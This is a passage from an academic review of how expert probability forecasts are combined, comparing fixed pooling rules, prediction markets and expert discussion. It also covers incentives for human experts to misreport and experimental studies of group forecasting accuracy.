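Every informative announcement reduces the remaining uncertainty on average. For an observer who hears the conversation but has no other evidence, each announcement lowers the expected Brier score by the average squared difference between the speaker's probability and the observer's. The expected score can't start above 0.25 or fall below 0, so announcements that typically differ from the observer's probability by 0.1 can happen at most 25 times.

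A larger group needs more messages, but the number still doesn't depend on how much its members know. Computation is a worse obstacle. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate such a conversation, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is at least a million when ε is 0.1. Aaronson acknowledges that this isn't practical.

Fast agreement is useful only if the agreed forecast is accurate. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, show that it is when the experts' evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that one expert's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The two coins are complements instead, because seeing one coin doesn't improve the expected Brier score, but seeing the second as well lowers it from 0.25 to 0.

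The two weather forecasters satisfy the condition. The first forecast lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0.16, and adding the second lowers it by only a further 0.042, to 0.118. If both announce 0.8 and know that their evidence is separate, both will move to 0.94, which is what they would believe if they shared all their evidence.

The condition must continue to hold as the conversation reveals parts of the evidence. Suppose the two coins come from one of two equally likely machines, one that makes them match 90% of the time and one that makes them match 10% of the time, and both people know which. Overall, the evidence has diminishing value, because one person's evidence lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0.09 and the other's lowers it from 0.09 to 0. But once the machine is common knowledge, only the coins are left to learn about, and neither is useful without the other. Both people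 say 0.9, or both say 0.1, and neither changes their forecast after that.

If the condition holds throughout, any conversation that ends in close agreement also ends near the answer the experts would give after sharing all their evidence. However, Frongillo and colleagues' general guarantee is weak. To ensure that the average squared distance from that answer is at most 0.01, the experts would typically have to agree to within about 0.00006. If they instead tell each other their initial probabilities, rounded to the nearest tenth, a single exchange guarantees the same accuracy. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents the result for a broad class of measures, including the one that corresponds to the log score.

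*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies two agents who advise a third on what to do. In the version based on Aumann's theorem, the two agents take turns naming the action they think best. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that a short conversation could solve. The paper's own protocol works under strictly weaker assumptions than Frongillo and colleagues' condition. Designing the conversation around the decision can therefore be better than waiting for the experts to agree.

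All these results assume that the experts are honest Bayesians with a common prior. The guarantees of accuracy also require suitable evidence, which the analyst usually can't confirm without knowing the evidence. An analyst who knew it would have little need for the theorem.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, experts interact by trading contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. The price of such a contract lies between $0 and $1 and can be read as a probability. Traders respond to one another only through prices, under rules fixed in advance, so a market is nearly as mechanical as a pooling function. The function it resembles depends on how the traders bet.

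Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that traders follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. They also assume that traders neither learn from the price nor consider their own effect on it, and that supply equals demand. The price is then the linear pool, with weights proportional to the traders' wealth.

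Suppose the two experts have $100 each and trade contracts on A. The linear pool gives a price of $0.40. Under the Kelly rule, expert 1 bets a third of their wealth, $33.33, on A at this price, which buys 83.33 contracts. Expert 2 bets half their wealth, $50, against A, which buys 83.33 contracts on the other side at $0.60 each, so the market balances. At any higher price, expert 2 would sell more contracts than expert 1 would buy.

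If A happens, expert 1 ends with $150 and expert 2 with $50, so in the next market their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Bayes' rule would give the same weights to someone who had started by considering each expert equally likely to be right, and Raiffa's updated linear pool changes its weights in the same way. The market therefore gives more weight to experts who have forecast better, without anyone calculating a weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, over any sequence of events, the market's total log score is worse than trader i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total is at most 4.6 worse than the best trader's, however many events there are.

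Traders with a different attitude to risk produce a logarithmic pool. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, assume constant risk aversion, which means that the size of a trader's bets doesn't depend on their wealth. A trader with probability P and risk aversion c buys

(1/c) × [ln(P/(1 − P)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

contracts at price p, where a negative number means selling. Setting total demand to zero makes the log odds of the price a weighted average of the traders' log odds, with weights proportional to 1/c. If the two experts are equally risk-averse, the price of A is 0.38. If expert 1 is willing to take twice as much risk, it rises to 0.45.

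Pennock and Wellman regard this as an answer to Simon French's complaint that nobody can say what the weights in a pool mean. Here the weights measure traders' willingness to take risks. But a trader who is willing to take risks may not be knowledgeable, and because these traders' bets don't depend on their wealth, losing money doesn't reduce their influence.

Many markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, show that traders with constant risk aversion who return repeatedly to such a program bring the price to a geometric mean of beliefs, whatever order they trade in. In a related model, *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) finds that the program's initial price has the same effect as another trader's opinion.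 Yu and colleagues also cite a result that traders who don't mind risk but have limited budgets bring the price to the median belief.

Pooling models of markets usually assume that traders have different priors and don't learn from prices. Models in the tradition of Aumann assume a common prior and private evidence, so traders learn from prices until they agree. In theory, perfectly rational traders of this kind shouldn't bet against each other, since an offer to trade is evidence that the other side knows something. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a compromise in which traders bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet. Such a trader behaves as if they had averaged their own probability with the market price, much like an expert in DeGroot's model, and has proportionally less weight in the pool.

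Betting gives traders a reason to act on their real opinions, but experts in a survey may have no such reason to report theirs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies experts who each want an equal-weight linear pool to be as close as possible to their own belief. In the running example, expert 1 would exaggerate by reporting 1 and expert 2 by reporting 0, so the pool would give A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4. If their beliefs were 0.6 and 0.9, they would report 0.2 and 1, and the pool would equal the first expert's belief of 0.6.

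Markets also have strategic problems. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a trader may hold back information to profit from it later. They cite a result by Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner that, roughly, traders have an incentive to reveal everything at the first opportunity when their evidence consists of substitutes in a suitably strong sense. In the two-coin example, a contract that pays out if the coins match would start at $0.50, and neither person would see a reason to trade. If one of them revealed their coin, only the other would know the answer and be able to profit from it.

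## Which guarantees are lost when experts interact

Anyone can prove what a pooling function will do before a single expert has reported. Every linear pool preserves unanimity, for example, whoever the experts are and whatever they know. An argument in four steps explains why a discussion offers no such assurance:

1. The axioms restrict how the pooled distribution depends on the opinion profile.
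2. The result of a discussion also depends on things outside the profile, such as the evidence the experts mention, how persuasive and senior they are, and who speaks first.
3. The same profile can therefore lead to different joint opinions.
4. A procedure that can turn one profile into several joint opinions is not a pooling function, so no axiom holds for it by construction.

Two hydrologists who gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for a flood settled on 0.1 because they discovered that they had different floods in mind. Two others who gave the same probabilities but disagreed about the same flood might have settled on 0.4.

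The result of an interaction could still be described as a function if its inputs include everything the experts knew and said. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that the concept of an aggregation rule can cover informal mechanisms, such as groups of animals that choose by moving. But nobody can write down such a function for a panel of experts, and the axioms restrict only how the result depends on the reported probabilities.

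The second step is an empirical claim. If experts behaved exactly as in DeGroot's model, with the same weights on every topic, their discussion would be equivalent to a linear pool and would satisfy its axioms. The argument therefore shows only that the procedure can't ensure that the axioms hold, not that discussions always violate them. Whether this matters depends on which guarantee is at stake.

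### Answers, audits and weights

A pooling function gives an answer for every admissible profile, whereas experts who talk may fail to agree. Organisers can promise to average the experts' opinions if they don't agree, as in later descriptions of SHELF, but the promise can affect the discussion. Suppose the two experts in the running example, who gave A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, are about to agree on 0.3. Expert 1 can refuse and get the average, 0.4, instead. Still, this loss is the easiest to repair, and a failure to agree may be useful to whoever asked the question.

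Repeatability is harder to replace. Hanea and colleagues, who tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament, describe consensus through discussion as a kind of "self-weighting" that sacrifices verifiability and reproducibility. Suppose one expert gives a merger a 0.8 chance of success and four others give it 0.2, so the average is 0.32. If the first expert turns out to own shares in one of the companies, the analyst can remove that forecast and publish 0.2. After a discussion, the other four may have been swayed by the shareholder's arguments, and reconvening them without the shareholder would not undo that.

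An analyst can also cross-validate a fixed rule by choosing the weights on some test questions and checking them on the rest. The same reports can be reused for many such splits. Hanea and colleagues note in their 2021 review of elicitation methods that cross-validation isn't possible with behavioural aggregation. Organisers can still check a group's accuracy by scoring its answers to questions with known outcomes, even if they can't reconstruct its reasoning. That may be enough for a company making a private decision, but probably not for a regulator whose decision ends up in court.

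Discussion also hides how much weight each expert's forecast gets. An equal-weight pool satisfies the anonymity axiom, meaning the result stays the same if the experts swap reports. In a meeting, a group may reach a different answer if the director says 0.6 and the trainee says 0.2 than if the director says 0.2 and the trainee says 0.6.

An outsider also cannot work out the weights afterwards. If the experts at 0.6 and 0.2 agree on 0.5, expert 1 may have had a weight of 0.75, or both may have changed their minds after looking up a report that neither had read. If they agree on 0.7, no weights between 0 and 1 could have produced the answer. Unequal influence helps a group that only wants accuracy if the experts who know more have more influence, but it is a problem if influence depends on rank.

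### When a unanimous group moves from 0.6 to 0.75

If two experts each give an event a probability of 0.6, any pooling rule that preserves unanimity must also give 0.6. After talking to each other, however, both experts might give 0.75. They may have polarized, each gaining confidence merely from hearing the other agree, or they may have correctly combined two separate pieces of evidence.

Both experts might have started at 3/7 (about 0.43), which is odds of 3 to 4, and then each learned something that doubled the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, they double the odds twice, to 12 to 4, and 0.75 is correct. If both experts had read the same report, the odds should have doubled only once, and 0.75 counts the report twice.

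If the experts had instead started at 0.75 and each had separate evidence that halved the odds, they would also both say 0.6, but the probability based on both pieces of evidence should be 0.43.

Evidence that isn't independent can move the answer even further. Suppose two engineers each watch one gauge to judge whether a pipe is leaking. One high reading usually means a leak, but two at once usually mean a power surge. Out of every 30 times a given gauge reads high, the other gauge is normal 20 times, and the pipe is leaking in 17 of those cases. Both gauges are high the other 10 times, and the pipe is leaking in only one of those cases. An engineer who sees only one high reading is therefore correct to give a leak a probability of 18/30, or 0.6. When both gauges are high, both engineers will say 0.6, but they should change their answer to 0.1 once they compare readings.

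| What lies behind two reports of 0.6 | Correct joint probability |
|---|---|
| Both started at 0.43 and have separate evidence for the event | 0.75 |
| Both started at 0.43 and have the same evidence | 0.60 |
| Both started at 0.75 and have separate evidence against the event | 0.43 |
| Two high gauges | 0.10 |

The gauges follow a construction that Sobel (2006) used in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* to prove that, as long as nobody is certain, any set of individual probabilities is compatible with any joint probability for a group that pools its information perfectly. The formula for independent evidence doesn't help here, because the reports contain neither the starting points nor any sign that the evidence is independent.

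Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) accept that rational updating can produce polarization, but consider that explanation implausible in many settings. They describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who give too much weight to other people's statements when those statements come from common sources.

A record of the discussion could help decide between the two explanations. It would need to include each expert's starting probability, the evidence each brought, who already knew that evidence, and each expert's private estimate afterwards. If one engineer wrote "my gauge is high" and the other replied "so is mine", a reader could see that they had combined two separate observations. If both cited the same inspection report, a rise to 0.75 would look like double counting.

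The IDEA tournament's website logged how many comments and resources participants added, and how many resources they viewed and rated. These counts show that participants exchanged something, but a reader would need the text to tell whether it was new to anyone. Even with a full transcript, the reader would have to judge whether a piece of evidence doubles the odds.

Experts who exchange only probabilities can't tell whether a colleague's 0.6 comes from evidence or from a different prior. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, model deliberation among people who can't observe each other's priors. All private information eventually comes out if the priors are correlated, but if they are independent, some of it never does, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely.

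A chair could restore unanimity preservation by skipping discussion of every question on which the experts' first estimates agree. That would prevent polarization on those questions, but it would also stop the engineers from learning about the power surge. Losing the axiom is harmful only if the experts already share their evidence.

### Agendas, timing and related questions

Eventwise independence prevents whoever sets the questions from changing a pooled answer by adding other questions. Suppose a town asks a panel how likely a dam is to fail this winter, and the chair, who wants a high figure, adds a question about record rainfall. If the experts forecast separately and a linear pool combines their forecasts, their answers about rain don't enter the calculation for the dam. In a meeting, the chair also controls the order of the questions and the time for each, so the panel can spend an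 hour on storms before it discusses the dam, and one worried expert can alarm the others.

If discussing storms for an hour showed the panel a danger it had overlooked, the higher figure is an improvement. Losing the guarantee matters mainly when the parties distrust the chair, and they can reduce the loss by agreeing on the agenda beforehand.

When experts interact, the result can also depend on when evidence arrives. In the running example, the logarithmic pool gives A a probability of 0.536 whether the experts learn that C is impossible before or after pooling. Suppose instead that they discuss the question before this news and agree on (0.48, 0.3, 0.22). Removing C then gives A a probability of 0.615. If the news had come first, they would have started with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.4 for A and discussed only A and B, and nothing would have required them to agree on 0.615. Someone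 who controls the news can therefore influence the result by choosing when to release it.

Collecting all the evidence before the meeting removes this opportunity. If more evidence arrives later, the group can meet again and consider who had expected it, which a logarithmic pool with fixed weights can't do.

Discussion can also produce probabilities that don't fit together. A group that considers A, B and C one at a time might agree on 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1, whereas a linear pool of complete distributions always adds up to 1. But this guarantee doesn't extend to every kind of estimate. Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP, where GDP is the product of the other two:

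| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians for productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, and the averages imply 3,090 billion. Dietrich and List prove that, given two further conditions, no rule always gives consistent results for three or more variables connected in this way if it treats the experts equally and determines each variable separately.

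One of these conditions is that the pooled opinion must not change when an expert adopts it as their own. The theorem does not apply to linear pools of probabilities because they violate this condition. For example, two equally weighted experts at 0.6 and 0.2 have a pool of 0.4, but if the first expert then adopts 0.4, the pool falls to 0.3.

Letting experts interact doesn't guarantee coherent forecasts, but where a fixed rule doesn't guarantee them either, interaction gives the experts a chance to fix inconsistencies. For example, three economists could notice that their joint figures don't multiply correctly and discuss which figure they trust least, which isn't possible with a rule that averages each column.

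### A worse score than the experts started with

The linear pool's Brier score is never worse than the weighted average of the experts' scores, but the score of a forecast reached by discussion can be. Suppose experts at 0.6 and 0.2 discuss the event and agree on 0.7, and it doesn't happen. The group scores 0.49, compared with an average of 0.20 for the experts' original forecasts and 0.16 for their equal-weight pool.

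If the event does happen, the group scores 0.09 and the pool 0.36. Moving to 0.7 gives a better expected score than averaging if such events happen more than 55% of the time, since 0.55 is halfway between the two forecasts. A user with a record of similar discussions can check how often they do. Without one, the user gives up a small guaranteed benefit for an uncertain one that may be larger. That could be worthwhile for someone who makes hundreds of forecasts but not for someone who makes a single important decision.

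Statistical corrections fitted to independent reports can also fail when experts interact. Squaring the odds was the right correction when the two weather forecasters both said 0.8. If they share their evidence before reporting, both will already say the correct 0.94, and squaring the odds would raise it to 0.996.

Estimates of the dependence between experts can also become wrong once the experts interact. Suppose five equally good experts have errors with a correlation of 0.2, so their average has 0.36 times the error variance of one expert. A discussion then halves each expert's variance but raises the correlation to 0.8. The variance of the average becomes half of 0.84, or 0.42 times that of one expert before the discussion. The average is now slightly worse, even though each expert is much better. An analyst who still assumed a correlation of 0.2 would calculate 0.18 and wrongly conclude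 that the average had improved.

Hanea and colleagues recommend asking test questions in the same format as the real ones, since good performance on one task may not carry over to another. By the same reasoning, weights for forecasts made after a discussion should come from test questions that the experts have also discussed. This takes more of the experts' time, but it removes the need to assume that weights from before the discussion still apply after it.

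### Can the guarantees be recovered?

Even if an axiom doesn't hold by construction, researchers can test whether groups tend to satisfy it. They could ask many panels about the dam, half of them after a question on rainfall, and compare the average answers. The result would hold only for panels, facilitators and questions like the ones tested, and it could miss effects that cancel out. If the rainfall question raised the answers of half the panels that were asked it by 0.2 and lowered the rest by 0.2, the average wouldn't change, although the agenda had affected every one of those panels.

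*On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) considers groups whose members have independent evidence that can be ranked from low to high. Almost any single combination of members' recommendations and group decision can be rational in that setting, but some sets of combinations from many groups can't all be rational. For instance, if every member recommends investing at least as much in one case as in another, a rational group will not invest less in the first case.

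A general tendency towards extreme decisions is weaker evidence of error, because rational groups can show this tendency simply by knowing more than their individual members. Roux and Sobel (2015) give conditions under which this happens in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*. For a user who mainly wants accuracy, testing directly whether discussion improves forecast scores would be more useful.

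Mixed procedures allow a different reply, which is to apply the axioms only to the last step. After the discussion, each expert privately gives a revised distribution, and the organisers average these. The guarantees then hold for the revised forecasts:

| Guarantee | What a final average restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | A result without agreement | – |
| Audit | Anyone can recalculate the average | Nobody can rerun the discussion |
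| Known weights | Weights on the revised forecasts | Each expert's influence on the others |
| Unanimity | The average keeps a revised forecast that all share | The group may have left a first forecast that all shared |
| Eventwise independence | Revised answers to other questions don't enter the calculation | Other questions may have shaped the discussion |
| Timing of evidence | Nothing; a logarithmic pool would handle news that arrives after the revisions | News before or during the discussion may change its course |
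| Coherence | The average of complete distributions adds up to 1 | Other relations, such as the one between productivity, employment and GDP |
| Brier score | No worse than the revised forecasts' average score | It may be worse than the first forecasts' average score |

The difference between nominal and actual weights can be large. Suppose expert 1 stays at 0.6 during the discussion while expert 2 moves from 0.2 to 0.5 after hearing only expert 1's opinion. The equal-weight average of their final opinions is 0.55, which is the same as averaging their original opinions with a weight of 0.875 on expert 1 and 0.125 on expert 2.

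The limit on the Brier score moves in the same way. If the experts revise their forecasts from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.6 and the event doesn't happen, the revised forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36, an average of 0.50. The pooled forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49, which is within the limit but far worse than the average of 0.20 that the original forecasts would have scored.

Averaging the experts' final forecasts can't restore what was lost in the discussion, but organisers who keep the first forecasts can still calculate the pooled forecast they would have had without it. They can then examine the questions where the two results are far apart.

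A more radical reply is that some of the axioms were wrong for these experts. Dietrich and List reject unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity when information is private. Sobel makes a similar point about decisions, that when the members of a group pool what they know, they may have good reason to choose an option they had all rejected.

This is a good answer to anyone who criticises a group merely for moving from 0.6 to 0.75, but it doesn't show that the group will move in the right direction or by the right amount. It also isn't an argument for discussion over calculation, because the multiplicative pool also fails to preserve unanimity, for the same reason, yet gives a repeatable answer. Discussion has the advantage when nobody knows the starting probabilities or how far the evidence overlaps, because the experts can ask each other. Even then, private information is no reason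 to give up an audit trail or protection from a biased chair.

### Misreporting

Fixed rules never guaranteed that experts would report honestly. Suppose expert 1 believes A has probability 0.6 and expert 2 believes it has probability 0.2. If both report honestly, the equal-weight logarithmic pool over A and "not A" gives A a probability of 0.38. If expert 1 reports 0.9 instead, the pool gives 0.6, which is what expert 1 believes.

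Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if a member can move the collective probability of some event towards their own by misreporting. They prove that, except in trivial cases, every consensus-preserving rule other than a dictatorship is manipulable. Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, reaches a similar result for continuous, externally Bayesian rules that treat experts equally. With three or more outcomes, there is always a situation in which an expert can bring the pool closer to their own opinion by lying, where closeness is measured by the ratios between probabilities.

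For a single yes-or-no event, an expert cannot pull the median towards their own belief by exaggerating. If three experts believe 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the third can raise the average from 0.43 to 0.5 by reporting 1, but the median stays at 0.3. The median is also externally Bayesian here, because shared evidence never changes the order of the experts' probabilities. With more than two outcomes, the medians may not add up to 1.

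Exaggerating by the right amount usually requires knowing what the others will report. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* assumes that the experts know one another's beliefs but the organiser doesn't. In the example where the experts believed 0.6 and 0.9, the first reported 0.2 only because the second planned to report 1. If the second had planned to report 0.3, the first's best report would have been 0.9. Experts who have never met can't adjust their reports this way, but they may learn everything they need to do so in a discussion.

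If every expert exaggerates, the pooled forecast can still be close to the average of their true beliefs. For a yes-or-no event with three experts, the paper's result implies that the pooled forecast is the median of their three true beliefs and the fixed values 1/3 and 2/3. If they believe 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the pooled forecast is 0.33, whereas honest reports would average 0.30.

Contact also makes it easier for experts paid by the Brier score to collude on a common report. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), by Neyman and Roughgarden, shows how to prevent this while keeping honest reporting optimal for each expert. Under its payment rule, a colluding group's total payment depends only on the average of its reports, and any change to that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

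In an open discussion, experts can mislead each other by withholding evidence, overstating its strength or holding out for a better compromise. But discussion also gives them some defence, because they can check a colleague's claim that a reservoir will close in March, while they cannot refute a colleague who only claims to believe a probability of 0.9. *Learning from Experts* describes a model by David Austen-Smith in which a decision maker learns more than self-interested experts would like to reveal by dividing them into groups, letting them talk only within their group, and taking one report from each.

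Mixed procedures can combine both kinds of risk. Suppose an expert who believes 0.6 learns in the discussion that the other two will give 0.2 and 0.4. If the expert reports honestly, the average is 0.4. Reporting 1 instead raises it to 0.53, and because the report is anonymous, nobody will ask the expert to explain it. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their good results with IDEA would hold among people who seek status or guard information. Using the median would keep the answer at 0.4 however much the expert exaggerated in the last round, but it would not help if the expert had already misled the other two.

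## Studies of human groups compared with fixed rules

Only experiments can show whether discussion improves forecasts enough to justify giving up the guarantees of a fixed rule. A complete experiment would record three forecasts for each question: the average of the experts' initial private estimates, the average of their private estimates after a discussion, and the forecast the group agrees on. Suppose two experts first estimate the probability of an event at 0.6 and 0.2, privately revise their estimates to 0.7 and 0.5 after talking, and finally agree on 0.7. The three forecasts are then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and if the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09. Exchanging information improved the score by 0.20, and having to agree improved it by another 0.07.

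Many studies compare only two of these forecasts. A study that compares the average of the first estimates with the agreed figure can't show whether a better result came from the exchange or from the agreement.

### Research up to 1999

Clemen and Winkler's 1999 survey covered the early comparisons. In 1978 David Seaver asked groups of students for probabilities on factual questions that an almanac could settle. Some groups used Delphi or the Nominal Group Technique, and others talked freely. The groups' probabilities were no better than simple or weighted averages of individual probabilities, although the students were more satisfied with the results of interaction.

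John Rohrbaugh in 1979 and Janet Sniezek in 1989 found that when groups estimated quantities, their joint judgments were more accurate than the average of their members' separate estimates. But when Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie reviewed the research on group accuracy in 1997, they concluded that the simple average was usually more accurate than the group. The exception was a 1994 study by Patricia Reagan-Cirincione, in which groups had a facilitator, a computer model and feedback on how members were reaching their judgments.

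Clemen and Winkler concluded that fixed rules and interacting groups performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the rules. They had little evidence about the situations that interest risk analysts, since most of the participants were students and many of the questions came from almanacs. Students with similar educations may have little to tell each other about the length of a river, so these experiments probably understate what a panel of specialists could gain from talking. But the groups were usually compared only with an average, which is underconfident when people have separate evidence, so a better fixed rule might have beaten some of the groups that did well.

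### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied a minimal form of interaction, in which people see each other's estimates but can't talk. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer that was close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest.

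When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer tended to lie nearer the edge of the group's new range, and sometimes outside it. The students also became more confident. A government that consulted such a group might take the narrow range of answers as a sign that the matter was nearly settled.

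The result is weaker evidence against interaction than the title suggests. As with Brier scores, the individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus the spread of their estimates. If the spread falls and the error of the average stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate. Seeing other people's numbers therefore made the students more accurate individually but did not improve their average. This would not have hurt someone who needed only the average, but it would have misled anyone who used the spread to judge how uncertain the answer was.

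The choice of fixed rule mattered much more than the exchange of estimates. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The arithmetic mean of the students' first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high, while the geometric mean was 174 and the median 170. For assaults, the true figure was 9,272, while the arithmetic mean was 135,051 and the geometric mean was 6,039. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean to measure the group's accuracy.

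*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* called the finding surprising because earlier Delphi research had found that feedback improved accuracy, whether the feedback was statistics or arguments. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) then tested whether the effect depends on who sees whose answers. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each answered alone and then had two chances to revise.

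In one condition, 40 people formed a network in which everyone saw the average answer of four others. In another, one person at the centre saw the average of the other 39, who saw only the central person's answer. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The errors below are in standard deviations of the first estimates:

| | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal network, group average | 0.70 | 0.62 |
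| Equal network, individuals | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| No contact, group average | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| No contact, individuals | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Central person pulls the group towards the truth, group average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person pulls the group away from the truth, group average | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the equal network, the group average improved in 12 of 13 trials, by about 11% overall, because people with larger errors tended to revise more, even among those who were equally far from their neighbours' average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 150. If the first moves a fifth of the way towards the second, and the second moves three fifths of the way towards the first, they end at 102 and 114, and their average improves from 120 to 108. The more accurate person has more influence because they revise less, although neither knows who is more accurate.

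However, the correlation between error and revision was only 0.25, so stubbornness was a weak sign of accuracy. When one person was at the centre, the result depended mainly on whether that person's guess pulled the group in the right direction. A person's errors on different kinds of question were almost uncorrelated, so the organisers could not have used people's other answers to pick a good central person.

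These results are closer to those of Lorenz and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. In both experiments, seeing other people's answers brought estimates closer together and made individuals more accurate. Becker and colleagues found a modest improvement in the average as well. Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that their groups' collective error also fell slightly, especially when students saw the arithmetic mean. That mean was usually far too high, but most students had guessed too low, so seeing it happened to move them in the right direction.

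### When unequal influence helps

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the effect of unequal influence depends on how people's first guesses are distributed. Suppose the right answer is 200 and five people guess 50, 100, 150, 200 and 3,000, so their mean is 700. If the guess of one person, picked at random, gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the rest, the group's answer improves to between 483 and 533 in four cases out of five. In the fifth, the person picked guessed 3,000, and the group's answer rises to 1,467.

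If the guesses had been 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, their mean of 200 would have been exactly right. Giving one person extra influence would then have made the answer worse, unless that person had guessed 200.

Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Unequal influence was associated with lower error when a curve with a long upper tail fitted the first guesses better than a normal curve, while equal influence was associated with lower error when the normal curve fitted better. They suggest that this can also explain conflicting results about discussion, since some people talk more or are more persuasive, which makes influence unequal.

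This explains well why experiments disagree, but it is a weak reason to give one person more influence. The theoretical part of the paper covers only how often unequal influence brings the group closer to the truth, not by how much. In the example, unequal influence helps four times out of five, but the average squared error rises because the fifth error is so large. A fixed rule also solves the problem with less effort, since nobody has to interact. The median of the five guesses is 150 and their geometric mean is 214, both far better than 700.

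### Averaging the answers of small groups

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) report an experiment in which a live audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, and finally gave revised individual answers. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the initial answers. Even the average from just four groups, or twenty people, was more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' answers.

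This is possible because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. Suppose individual guesses are 30 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The average of 5,000 guesses will still be wrong by about 30 metres. If discussion reduces the shared error to 5 metres and groups' answers have a standard deviation of 40 metres, the average of four such answers will typically be wrong by about 21 metres.

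Discussion could reduce a shared error in a way that seeing other people's numbers can't, because people can explain their methods. For example, someone might point out that a storey is about three metres high, so the group could estimate a height by counting storeys. The students in Zurich had no way to pass on such a method. Keeping groups separate also helps, because it stops mistakes that arise in one group's discussion from spreading to the others. A single panel can benefit from discussion, but it has no other groups' estimates to help average out its errors.

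In *Democratic forecast*, Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on forecasts rather than facts, and found that small groups predicted future events better than individuals and crowds did. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to general-knowledge questions. But neither experiment used professional experts, whose past performance a fixed rule can take into account.

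### Forecasting tournaments

The American intelligence research agency IARPA began a tournament in 2011 in which five university-based groups forecast political, economic and military events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in teams. Team members knew one another only by online names. They could share information and criticise one another's reasons, but each gave their own probability and did not have to agree with the others.

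Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that forecasters assigned to teams were better calibrated than those assigned to work alone, and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Because the assignment was random, better forecasters can't have produced this result by choosing to join teams. The project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These teams did very well, but their success is weaker evidence for teamwork because their members were already exceptional.

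IDEA, in which experts discuss their first estimates and then revise them privately, was developed in the same tournament. Hanea and colleagues analysed 155 questions answered by a total of 150 participants, who worked in groups of about ten. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most participants' average Brier scores improved after the discussion. Those who commented more, or shared and viewed more resources, tended to have better scores.

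Neither finding proves that the discussion caused the improvement. More active participants may have been more diligent forecasters. There was also no control group that revised its estimates without discussion, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge. In Becker and colleagues' control group, a second look alone improved the estimates very little, but those participants had one minute per answer and no new information. People forecasting news events can find out more between rounds even if they never talk to each other.

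Hanea and colleagues found that the correlation between participants' answers, given the outcomes, was effectively the same before and after discussion, although discussion is supposed to risk leading experts to make the same mistakes. If this correlation stays the same, a reduction in individual errors carries over fully to the average. The finding is reassuring about IDEA but may not apply to other procedures. In Becker and colleagues' equal networks, where people saw only numbers, the spread of answers fell by more than 40%.

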